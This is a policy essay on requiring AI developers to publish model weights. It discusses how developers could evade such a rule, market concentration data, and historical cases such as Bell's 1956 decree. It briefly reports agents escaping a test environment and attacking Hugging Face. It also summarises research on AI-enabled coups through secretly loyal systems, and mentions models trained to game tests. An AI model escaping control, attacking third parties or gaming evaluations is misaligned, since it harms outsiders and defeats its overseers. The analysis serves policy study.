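Conditions on public money have a similar limit. Attaching a release condition to research grants would mainly affect universities and smaller developers, many of which already publish. To influence the leading laboratories, the government would have to attach it to something they need, such as large public contracts. So far, American supporters of open models have mostly asked for support rather than a release requirement. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, for example, calls for more investment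 in open models in the United States. A bill that passed a House subcommittee in September 2026 would direct the Department of Commerce to support their adoption, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

### Keeping the best model inside the company

A release requirement triggered by sale does not apply to a model that its developer never sells. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reported that they included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts included proofs that a computer can check, written in the language Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

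Under a rule triggered by sale, OpenAI could have published all these results without having to release the model. It would have gained the scientific credit, while other mathematicians could not have used the model to produce more results. The analog-model mandate has the same gap, because its deadline is counted from when the large model is deployed.

Unreleased models can also affect outsiders by accident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight.

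A law would also have to specify whether sharing a model with selected partners counts as releasing it. For example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure.

A sale trigger could even increase concentration of power. Having to publish a model in order to sell it makes selling less attractive, but a company can still use an unpublished model internally to write software, do research or build its successor. Some companies may therefore keep their best models to themselves, and outsiders would lose even the paid access they have now.

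A legislature could avoid this by tying the duty to internal use or to the amount of computing used in training. There is some precedent for regulating models before their release, since the FRONTIER Act includes reporting on risks from internal use (Zvi, *AI #179 Part 2*). But publishing the weights is a much heavier obligation than filing a report, and requiring it the moment training ends would be reckless. A more workable rule would start a fixed delay at that point and let evaluators test the model before its release. Regulators would also need a way to learn that the model exists. If they relied on a computing threshold, they would have to update it as training became more efficient, and some developers would stay just below it.

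### Weaker models, missing parts and restrictive licences

A developer can also comply by publishing something less useful than legislators intended. Companies often release weaker models without being required to. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) give the example of Google, which publishes less capable open models alongside its stronger closed ones.

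The Manhattan Institute would require developers to release models that can compete with Chinese ones, which gives evaluators an outside standard. A developer could still train a model to do well on familiar tests and badly in ordinary work. Evaluators could make this harder by choosing the tests after the developer submits the model.

The analog-model mandate limits this kind of evasion by specifying the small model's size, architecture and training data. However, it requires only a general description of the data. An auditor with access to the laboratory's records could check whether both models used the same data, but outside researchers could not.

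Developers could also exploit the disagreement over what counts as open. Qiu and colleagues contrast a proposed framework in Singapore, under which open-source models should include everything needed to retrain them, with a 2023 American bill that mentions open-source models but does not define them. Under a vague law, a company would have good reason to publish the weights and withhold the data and code. A precise law would have to list each component and specify what happens when a company cannot legally share one, such as data licensed from someone else.

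A restrictive licence can make even a complete release useless to competitors. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters use Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. An American requirement that did not specify the licence might therefore produce many models that competitors could not freely use.

Companies can also change their terms later. *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024) recounts that the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies against using temporary or partial openness to consolidate power. A company might release its models openly until others depend on them, then keep the next version closed. The Manhattan Institute's release schedule would prevent this for as long as the company wanted to keep its antitrust protection.

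### Moving abroad and going to court

Some developers might move to a country without the requirement. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed a letter in the summer of 2026 in which they argued that restricting open models would drive development offshore. Opponents of a release requirement could argue that it would do the same.

A company could avoid a duty to release models trained in a particular country by moving, but if the duty applied to models sold there, it would also have to give up its customers in that country. Few laboratories would leave the American or European market to avoid publishing a small analog model, but some might leave a smaller market to avoid releasing the weights of their best one.

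In the United States, developers could also challenge the requirement in court by arguing that a duty to publish model weights is compelled speech. This argument would depend on courts deciding that weights are speech. Vagle (2026), discussing government licensing in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are.

### How developers respond to thresholds and penalties

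Qiu and colleagues study the choice between opening a model and paying a penalty as a game between two companies. One company, the developer, has built a general-purpose model, and the other can adapt it for a particular use. A regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and a penalty, p, for models below it. The companies bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, and the other company decides how much to improve it.

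Openness makes adaptation cheaper. The developer loses subscription and licensing income but gains reputation and saves on hosting. The penalty represents any regulatory burden that falls only on closed models, such as a fine or the loss of an exemption or antitrust safe harbour.

The game has three main outcomes under regulation. If the penalty is high enough for the chosen threshold, the developer opens the model only as far as the threshold requires. If the penalty is too low, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

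In the simplest version, revenue equals the model's performance, and the smallest penalty that makes the developer comply is:

p = θ × [α₀ + α₁ × (δ − ε − c)]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after adaptation, δ is the developer's share of the revenue if the model is closed, ε is the reputational gain, and c is the hosting cost. The first α₀ appears because Qiu and colleagues assume that a better model costs more to document and release safely.

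As an illustration, suppose that α₀ and α₁ both equal 1, that the developer would keep all the revenue from a closed model, and that ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. The part in square brackets is then 1.84. A threshold of 0.25 requires a penalty of 0.46, or 46% of the revenue, and a threshold of 0.5 requires 92%. Above a threshold of about 0.54, complying would cost the developer more than it earned, so a large enough penalty would make it withdraw the model rather than open it.

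If both performance figures were five times as high, the penalty would also need to be five times as high. A fixed fine might therefore persuade the developer of a weak model to comply, while the developer of a strong one treated it as a business expense. Qiu and colleagues recommend adjusting penalties to characteristics such as the model's performance.

They also find that a requirement can leave both companies better off when the original model is weak, because the adapter improves it enough to raise total revenue. When the model is strong, the requirement can at most shift income from the developer to the adapter. This is a problem for using such a rule against concentration of power, because the most powerful developers also have the most reason to resist it.

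The game leaves out several ways a developer could avoid a release requirement. In it, the model's initial quality is fixed, so the developer cannot publish a weaker substitute, and a model that never reaches the market earns nothing. OpenAI's mathematics results show that an unreleased model can still benefit its owner. The game also has only one developer. Qiu and colleagues point out that real companies might comply despite a small penalty if they expect their competitors to comply. Their results match the observation that more capable models tend to be more closed, but that pattern comes mostly from voluntary release decisions.

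The analog-model mandate requires little of laboratories, so a moderate fine might be enough to make them comply. The safe-harbour trade requires more, and the only penalty for refusing it is losing the antitrust protection. A laboratory will refuse if exclusive control of a capable model is worth more to it than that protection.

### Which kinds of power each design reaches

A requirement reduces a developer's economic power most if it makes the developer publish competitive models under permissive licences. The safe-harbour trade could achieve this for models below the frontier. Requiring release after a short fixed delay would go further, because it would cover the developer's full model. A tax makes closed models less profitable, but competitors gain no new technology if the developer pays it.

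Publishing a full model reduces the developer's control over that version, but none of the six designs gives outsiders a say in what the company builds next. Analog models would help researchers understand a frontier model, but its developer would still decide how it behaves and who may use it. Rules triggered by sale would not reduce developers' control over models they use only internally.

The effect on political power is harder to predict. A company that has published a model can no longer use access to it as leverage over a government. But officials would gain the power to decide which models pass an evaluation, how proprietary a product is, or whether a laboratory has earned its antitrust protection. They could use that power to reward allies or punish critics. Requiring release after a fixed delay, with few exceptions, would leave them less discretion.

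### When foreign rivals face no such rule

A country can require release only from companies within its legal reach, but people anywhere can download the released models. If the United States alone required its AI companies to release their models, developers in China could build on them without publishing anything in return. The requirement would narrow the gap between leading American companies and everyone else, including foreign governments. People who fear that a few American companies will control AI would want this result, but those who fear the Chinese government more would consider it a serious drawback.

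Many Chinese companies already publish their models. Hedlin writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute sees requiring American releases as a way to win users back.

Competition may bring some of these releases without a law. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes a researcher who expects competition to push leading companies to publish more capable models. The US and Chinese governments also call for developing open models in their AI action plans, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But Chinese companies appear to have no obligation to keep releasing models, and their incentives could change if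 they took the lead.

Safety conditions could put American releases at a disadvantage. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House told American companies in August 2026 that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. If American laboratories had to pass an independent evaluation before releasing a model and their Chinese competitors did not, the American models might arrive later or be less capable. That would weaken the commercial case for the Manhattan Institute's trade, even if the evaluations were worthwhile for safety.

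A country without leading laboratories would have to make release a condition of access to its market. If foreign developers complied, people everywhere would get the weights. If they withdrew, the country's customers would lose the models while customers elsewhere kept them. Several countries acting together could make withdrawal more expensive, and a border tax could treat domestic and foreign sellers equally. Neither measure would affect a foreign company that used its best model only in its own country.

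## Whether open models spread power when computing power stays concentrated

Even if developers could not avoid a release requirement, the companies that now have the chips, data centres and customers would keep them. Buterin's argument assumes that spreading a capability also spreads power. Whether this is true of AI depends on what people need besides the weights to run a model, compete with its developer, or resist an opponent who can run many more copies.

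### What a supplier loses by publishing weights

Anyone with suitable servers can sell access to an open-weight model, so its users can choose between suppliers. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied this on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Weighted by use, open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones. Competition among hosts explains part of that difference, but the closed models were also somewhat better. Open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

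Open models can also put pressure on closed ones if customers are willing to switch between them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace where the shares of open and closed models changed with their relative prices and capabilities. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4 has fallen over the past three years from about $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) to about $0.40. It attributes much of the fall to open models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, though better chips and more efficient methods must have contributed too.

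The third advantage is that nobody can withdraw a published model. In early June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop non-Americans from using its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to an AFP report in the newspaper Dawn, Anthropic found it too complex to screen its users and took both models offline for everyone. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) puts the outage at about 20 days. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6.

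Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 could only wait or switch to something else. If its weights had been public, they could have moved to another host or run their own copies. This is the best evidence that open weights reduce the power of governments as well as companies. Customers without their own servers are less protected, because a government can still order data centres in its territory to stop hosting a model.

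### Who profits when the model is free

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn less from an invention than the companies that follow them. He answered that competitors can copy many inventions, and that making money from an invention also requires complementary assets, such as factories or a sales network. If competitors can copy the invention but cannot easily get those assets, the profits go to whoever owns the assets.

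Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply this framework to AI. They doubt that patents and secrecy will keep new developers out for long, but still expect a few companies to dominate because incumbents control six complementary assets:

- computing infrastructure
- the systems that deliver a model's answers to users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- large amounts of non-public training data
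- feedback from users, which improves a model and so attracts more users

Publishing a model's weights does not supply the chips or training data needed to build one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a formal model in which openness lowers the cost of adapting an AI model, but chips and training data remain separate expenses.

A free model can make other assets, such as computing power, more valuable. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on a closed model, of which $16 pays for computing and $84 goes to the developer. She switches to an open model that costs the same to run, so she pays only the $16. Because it is cheaper, she then uses it three times as much. Her spending on computing rises to $48, and the developer loses its $84.

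The events after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 fit this pattern. Nvidia's share price fell sharply because investors feared that cheaper models would reduce demand for its chips. But according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), demand for computing did not fall, and people used both open and closed models more. R1 may not have caused this increase, since AI use was growing anyway.

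Owners of computing infrastructure have acted as though open models help them. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites a Microsoft spokesperson on why the company supported Meta's Llama even though Llama could hurt its partner OpenAI. The spokesperson said a choice of models would help Microsoft remain developers' preferred cloud platform. Foster says Google benefited similarly because its openness brought customers to its specialised AI servers.

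Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (for Business)*, conclude that openness is necessary for a level playing field in AI but far from sufficient. Outsiders can examine and adapt a fully open system, but only a few large companies can build one from scratch and offer it to the public at scale. Everyone else therefore inherits many of the original developer's decisions. Widder and colleagues add that large companies can use open releases to set technical standards.

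Figures on chips and spending support their point about scale. NTIA noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% in a year. Not all of that is for AI, but no university or start-up has a comparable budget. In the growth model described earlier, these resources would let the leaders pull further ahead.

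Some of these companies compete with their own customers. A cloud company may rent chips to a business that hosts open models while selling a closed model itself. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that European competition authorities think companies could shut out competitors by controlling access to computing, cloud services, data and distribution. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told NTIA that nothing required the main cloud companies to host open models.

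Nvidia sells the most widely used AI chips, publishes its own open models, and in September 2026 confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to leave the site open. Even if Nvidia keeps that promise, it could favour its own hardware through search rankings, default settings or paid hosting. Users could easily copy the model weights to another site, but it would be harder to get the community to move and to look there first.

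However, a chip maker's interests differ from those of an AI laboratory. Nvidia benefits from having many competing customers, so it has a reason to prevent a few laboratories from controlling all the models. Open release could therefore shift profits towards Nvidia and still give people more choice over which models they use.

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness to compete against other incumbents. They had Meta in mind but doubted that its commitment would last. By mid-2026 Meta had stepped back from its earlier advocacy of openness, as AFP reported, and Chinese companies were supplying most of the strongest open models. This supports their view that open models depend on the strategy of large companies, although more such companies emerged than they expected.

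### Android as an example of open code under one company's control

Google publishes the core of its Android phone system as open-source software, so any manufacturer can change it and sell phones that run it without paying for the code. Yet Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, point out that the mobile market remains concentrated and that Google still has considerable control over Android's development. Slater worked on public policy at Google until 2022.

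Google's control over Android comes largely from software whose code it does not publish. Most customers want Google's app store, the Play Store, and services such as Google Maps. Manufacturers need a separate licence to include these, and Google can attach conditions to it. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had required manufacturers to install its search app and Chrome browser if they wanted the Play Store, and had barred manufacturers who wanted its apps from selling any device that ran an unapproved version of Android. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 an EU court upheld most of the decision but reduced the fine slightly.

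Manufacturers could therefore use the code freely only if they gave up Google's services. Amazon did so, and sells tablets with its own version of Android and its own app store. After the United States restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, Huawei could keep using the open code, but its new phones lost Google's apps and sold far worse outside China. American limits on its chip supply also hurt sales, so the missing apps explain only part of the fall.

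Developers of AI products depend less on any one model than phone makers do on the Play Store. A developer can often replace one language model with another by changing a few settings and retesting the product, whereas an Android app needs further work to run on an iPhone. Android more closely resembles the harness, the software around the model that controls what an AI agent can see, remember and do.

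Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that power is moving from models to harnesses. He advises developers to store an agent's accumulated memory in a portable format. Shrivastava describes a case from Mozilla's report in which an outside company's harness beat a laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months, the laboratory had adapted its harness to its latest model and overtaken the best outside alternative. One case cannot establish a trend, but it shows how a company that controls both the model and the harness can use one to improve the other. A requirement to release only weights would let such a company keep its harness closed.

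### Who leads among open models

Economists use several indices to measure how concentrated a market is. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. If four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market, the HHI is:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

A monopoly scores 1, and a market split among many tiny companies scores close to 0. Squaring the shares gives the largest companies most of the weight.

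The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all developers. It is the average difference in share over every pair of developers, including each developer paired with itself, divided by twice the average share. A score of 0 means that all developers have the same share, and a score near 1 means that very few of them hold almost everything. The table gives both measures for three invented markets.

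| Market | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers with 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| Four developers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Four developers with 24% each, and 96 hobbyists who share the remaining 4% | 0.23 | 0.92 |

The hobbyists in the third market make its HHI slightly lower than the first market's, but they raise the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.92. Because hobbyists publish many open models, a high Gini coefficient among open developers does not by itself show that anyone dominates.

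Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, applied both indices to downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, leaving 851,000 models that accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Their main measure counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses.

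Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration fell after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that thousands of people adapted to different artistic styles. Developers outside the 20 largest increased their share from 20% to more than 50%, even when Longpre and colleagues credited adapted models to the developer of the original. Companies' share fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%.

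Concentration began to rise again in 2025, mainly because of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Together they received 14% of the downloads of models created in the preceding year. Chinese developers as a whole received 17.1% of these downloads, and American developers received 15.8%. The most downloaded publisher, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% and mostly repackages other developers' models so that they run more efficiently.

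These figures show that leadership among open developers can change quickly, which would be unlikely if the early leaders had locked in their users. But the data exclude closed models, so the HHI can fall whatever happens to OpenAI's or Anthropic's share of the whole market. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a student who tries a model once counts as much as a company that downloads it and then serves a million customers.

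The sizes of downloaded models give some evidence of how much computing power users have. The mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million, up from 326 million in 2023. Longpre and colleagues infer that most users' access to computing has grown modestly, while a few can run very large models. Kimi K2, a popular open model from Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, so most Hugging Face users could not run it at home even though anyone may download it.

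Four of the nine people who wrote the study work at Hugging Face, which benefits if people see its site as central to AI. But the dataset is public, so other researchers can check the calculations.

### A third of the work and 4% of the money

Mozilla claims in its 2026 report on open-source AI that open models account for about a third of AI use but earn 4% of the revenue. Krikorian repeats the comparison and calls the gap the prize in the fight over open AI.

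The two numbers come from different periods. As Shrivastava explains, open models processed nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, whereas the 4% revenue share is from May to September of that year, when they processed about a fifth. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report but correctly pairs the 4% with 20% of usage. Both figures come from Nagle and Yue, who found that open models had 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue.

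The low share of revenue is almost entirely a result of low prices. If s is the open models' share of tokens and r is their price relative to closed models, then:

open share of revenue = (s × r) / (s × r + 1 − s)

If open models process 20.67% of tokens at 15.7% of the price of closed models, they earn 3.9% of revenue, very close to what Nagle and Yue measured. At the same relative price, a third of tokens would bring in about 7% of revenue. Mozilla's comparison therefore exaggerates the gap, but the gap is still large.

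The next table sets out the main measurements from OpenRouter.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | Tokens | Open models: 21% |
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | Revenue | Open models: 4% |
| Shrivastava, on Mozilla's report | Late 2025 | Tokens | Open models: nearly a third |
| AFP, in Dawn | January–June 2026 | Usage | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together: from 55% to 33% |
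| Shrivastava, on Mozilla's report | June 2026 | Requests | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together: about 49% |

The closed leaders have a much larger share of requests than of tokens. Shrivastava explains that open models do a disproportionate share of long tasks, such as writing software, in which one request can use many tokens. In a 2026 snapshot, the investor Tunguz found that open models had reached 69.1% of tokens among models he could identify as open or closed. At the 2025 price ratio, that would be about 26% of revenue, but prices have changed since then.

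None of these figures represents the whole AI market. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of spending on running language models, and it is designed to make switching easy, so it attracts people willing to try alternatives. Its data exclude chatbot subscriptions, large companies' direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and open models that people run on their own machines. The fall from 55% to 33% is good evidence that these developers moved away from the leading closed companies in early 2026, but weak evidence about large businesses. A company can also lose share while its sales grow.

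Most of those who publish these numbers have a stake in what they show. Mozilla promotes open-source AI and signed the July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The "third" appears to come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published with OpenRouter, a company it invests in. The closed laboratories could correct any bias in the numbers by publishing comparable data.

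It is also unclear whether a low share of revenue means little power. Low prices can reduce open models' share, but they save customers money, which is one of the benefits Buterin wants from openness. The revenue in Nagle and Yue's data comes from selling access to models, so much of the open models' 4% goes to hosting companies, and a developer such as DeepSeek may get nothing when someone else hosts its model. But laboratories pay for the next generation of models partly with revenue from the current one. If closed developers collect 96% of that revenue, they have more money to stay ahead, while open developers depend on investors, governments or profits from another business.

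Nagle and Yue found many cases in which customers used a closed model even though an open one cost less and scored higher on benchmarks. They estimate that switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, assuming that the pattern on OpenRouter holds elsewhere and ignoring the cost of switching. Nagle, quoted in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, explains that switching is expensive at first because companies build and refine many other tools around a closed model.

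Mozilla's survey of developers suggests that support from suppliers is another complementary asset. Among organisations that adopted open models, 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% of those that adopted closed models. Projects reached production 67% of the time with support from an established technology supplier and 33% of the time when organisations did everything themselves. Large companies had more success than small companies with closed models, but company size made little difference with open models. A law that put more open models on the market would not provide this support, although companies might start selling it if there were enough good models to build on.

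### Whether wider access would prevent a seizure of power

Cheaper models and a choice of hosts would do little to stop someone from taking control of a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of this work instead, which would remove a check on leaders that doesn't depend on a constitution.

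Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. The head of a government or company could deploy AI systems loyal to that person alone. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, including military systems. Or a small group could have exclusive access to capabilities that matter in a coup, such as hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. They recommend sharing access to powerful AI among several independent institutions so that none has it alone.

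Open release would give everyone the model, which would reduce exclusive access to the published version and let outsiders examine its weights for hidden loyalties. But it would also let anyone retrain the model to obey them without objection, making it easier for a leader to deploy AI systems loyal to that person alone. A developer's safeguards might make a closed model refuse to help plan a coup, but a general who downloaded an open model could remove such safeguards.

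Open release also doesn't change how many copies of a model each side has the chips to run. Suppose a group inside a government can run a million copies, while universities, courts, journalists and opposition parties together can run 10,000. Without the release, those institutions would have had no model or only a weaker one, but even with it, the group can run a hundred times as many copies as they can.

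Whether 10,000 copies would be enough depends on the task. To expose a secret loyalty in a military system or fraud in an election, investigators need to find the evidence only once, and publishing it can alert everyone else, so a few capable systems could make a great difference. The number of copies matters more in surveillance, mass persuasion or a long series of cyberattacks, because a million copies can watch more people and probe more targets. For these tasks, control of chips would probably decide the outcome even if both sides had identical weights.

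A group that already controlled the police could also seize its opponents' data centres or cut off their electricity. Copies of models on private computers would survive, but ordinary computers can run only small models. If the release requirement applied only once a model was sold, the group could also use a better model it had never published, leaving its opponents with worse models and less computing power.

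No coup of this kind has happened, so these are arguments about what AI might make possible. If they are right, open release helps prevent abuses that depend on secrecy but is only a weak check on a group with far more computing power. The events of June 2026 illustrate a milder form of political power. When the US government can decide who may use a leading closed model, people outside the United States depend on its permission. Open weights would give them an alternative if they had access to hardware that could run the model.

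*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that equal votes in a democracy seem fair partly because citizens bring roughly similar mental abilities to a decision. That assumption becomes harder to defend if AI gives much better advice to people who can afford the best models. Releasing model weights for free would help only those who could also pay for the computing power to run them.

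### Adding public computing power

If computing power is the bottleneck, a government could combine a release requirement with publicly funded computing. Lovén argues that each measure may fail without the other. If weights are open but computing stays private, only whoever owns the chips can audit and use the models. Public computing without open weights may just give people subsidised access to closed models, and the body that runs the programme becomes the new gatekeeper. He suggests tying the two together, for instance by requiring public computing centres to provide access to open weights.

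*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two existing programmes that pool publicly funded computing for researchers, the US National AI Research Resource and the European programme EuroHPC. The language model BLOOM was also built with public computing. According to Slater and Masiello, more than 1,000 researchers worked on it for a year and trained it for 117 days on a French public supercomputer, with a computing grant worth about €3 million. BLOOM could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, but it did not match the leading commercial models. Compared with BLOOM's €3 million grant, training GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million.

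The difference in scale has grown since then. In 2023 a US government task force requested $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource. That is about $430 million a year, or roughly 0.06% of the capital spending the four technology companies planned for 2026. A public programme on this scale could not train models that compete with theirs.

Running and adapting existing models is much cheaper than training new ones, so a release requirement would make public computing more useful by giving researchers better open models. A few thousand chips could let universities test published models, help smaller countries adapt them to local languages, and give small companies somewhere to host them. Supporting these uses is a more modest and more realistic aim than breaking up control of the frontier. NTIA similarly expected open weights in general to make markets for AI applications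 more competitive but to have little effect on the most advanced models.

People can copy model weights without limit, but one user's computing time leaves less for everyone else, so someone has to decide who gets it. Garrido-Merchán draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. Where these arrangements lasted, users could usually help change the rules, and the people who monitored the resource answered to the users. A computing centre could follow this model by giving researchers and other users a say in how it allocates time.

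Public computing most needs to be independent when it is supposed to check political power. A centre run by the president's office would be little use to people investigating the president. To check the executive, courts, legislatures, universities and local governments would need machines that it could not easily switch off.

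## What earlier cases of compulsory sharing did to markets and invention

No government has yet made AI companies publish their models on a large scale, so the best evidence on compulsory sharing comes from older technologies. Governments have forced companies to license telephone and chemical patents, courts have cancelled patents, and France has told its government agencies to prefer open-source software. Economists who studied these cases mostly asked whether openness led to more follow-on invention (new work that builds on existing technology). They less often measured whether the original owner became less dominant. Both questions matter for spreading power, because outsiders can invent a great deal while the leading company keeps its customers.

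### The Bell decree of 1956

In the 1950s the Bell System, run by American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), provided most telephone service in the United States. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the market. In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing Bell of shutting out other manufacturers by signing exclusive contracts and refusing to license its patents.

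The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3% of all US patents in force, free of charge. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but had to license them to anyone who applied. The decree also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications but let it keep Western Electric.

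*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures follow-on invention by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. Inventors had to cite any Bell patent they built on, even if it was free to use. The study matches 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, technical field and number of citations before 1949. The table gives yearly citations per patent, calculated from the study's estimates.

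| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Difference | −0.004 | +0.016 | +0.020 |

Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so citations fell in both groups, but they fell less for Bell's patents. Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year (0.179 − 0.064), so the extra 0.020 is an increase of 17%. The absolute increase is small, at one more citation a year for every 50 patents, or about 940 over six years if the effect was the same for all 7,820. Watzinger and his co-authors value the resulting inventions at $5.7 billion in today's dollars, which is an upper bound because it assumes nobody would have made them without the decree.

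General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America already had licences from Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and they did not start citing Bell's patents more often. This suggests that the pattern did not come from a general boom in Bell's technical fields.

Small newcomers gained the most. Citations by young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%. Citations by everyone else rose by 6%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Before the decree, Bell preferred to license its patents in exchange for other companies' patents, and start-ups had few to offer. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later called the 1949 lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

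Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications, although 42% of Bell's patents were in that field. Other manufacturers could now use Bell's telephone patents, but the main buyers of telephone equipment were Bell's own local companies, which refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market to sell in. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study. In the working paper, they also counted all new patents in narrow technical categories, whether or not they cited Bell. By that measure telecommunications gained too, but about half as many patents per category as other fields.

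The decree therefore increased invention without ending Bell's dominance of its own market. In the mid-1970s Western Electric still had 82% of the equipment market. The government sued again in 1974, and this suit led to the company's breakup. From 1984 the local telephone companies were independent and could buy from anyone. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the share of equipment these companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. It also estimates that telecommunications patents by American inventors rose by 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) compared with similar technologies in which Bell had not been active.

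The decree and the break-up were 28 years apart, and telephone technology changed in between, so the remedies may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference fits the witness's complaint that a lack of customers hurt competitors more than a lack of patents.

### How Bell responded

Bell itself proposed compulsory licensing in 1954, after the Attorney General asked for concessions that would cause it "no real injury". AT&T's shares rose by about 11% relative to other large companies early that year, as the settlement took shape. Investors probably thought that licensing would hurt AT&T much less than losing Western Electric. An AI company might similarly offer to publish its weights if the alternative was losing its data centres or its cloud business.

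Bell also tried to limit what it gave away. Only patents issued before 24 January 1956 had to be free, so from early 1955 Bell delayed its pending applications so more of them would be issued after that date. An AI release requirement with a fixed starting date would give developers a similar reason to adjust their timing.

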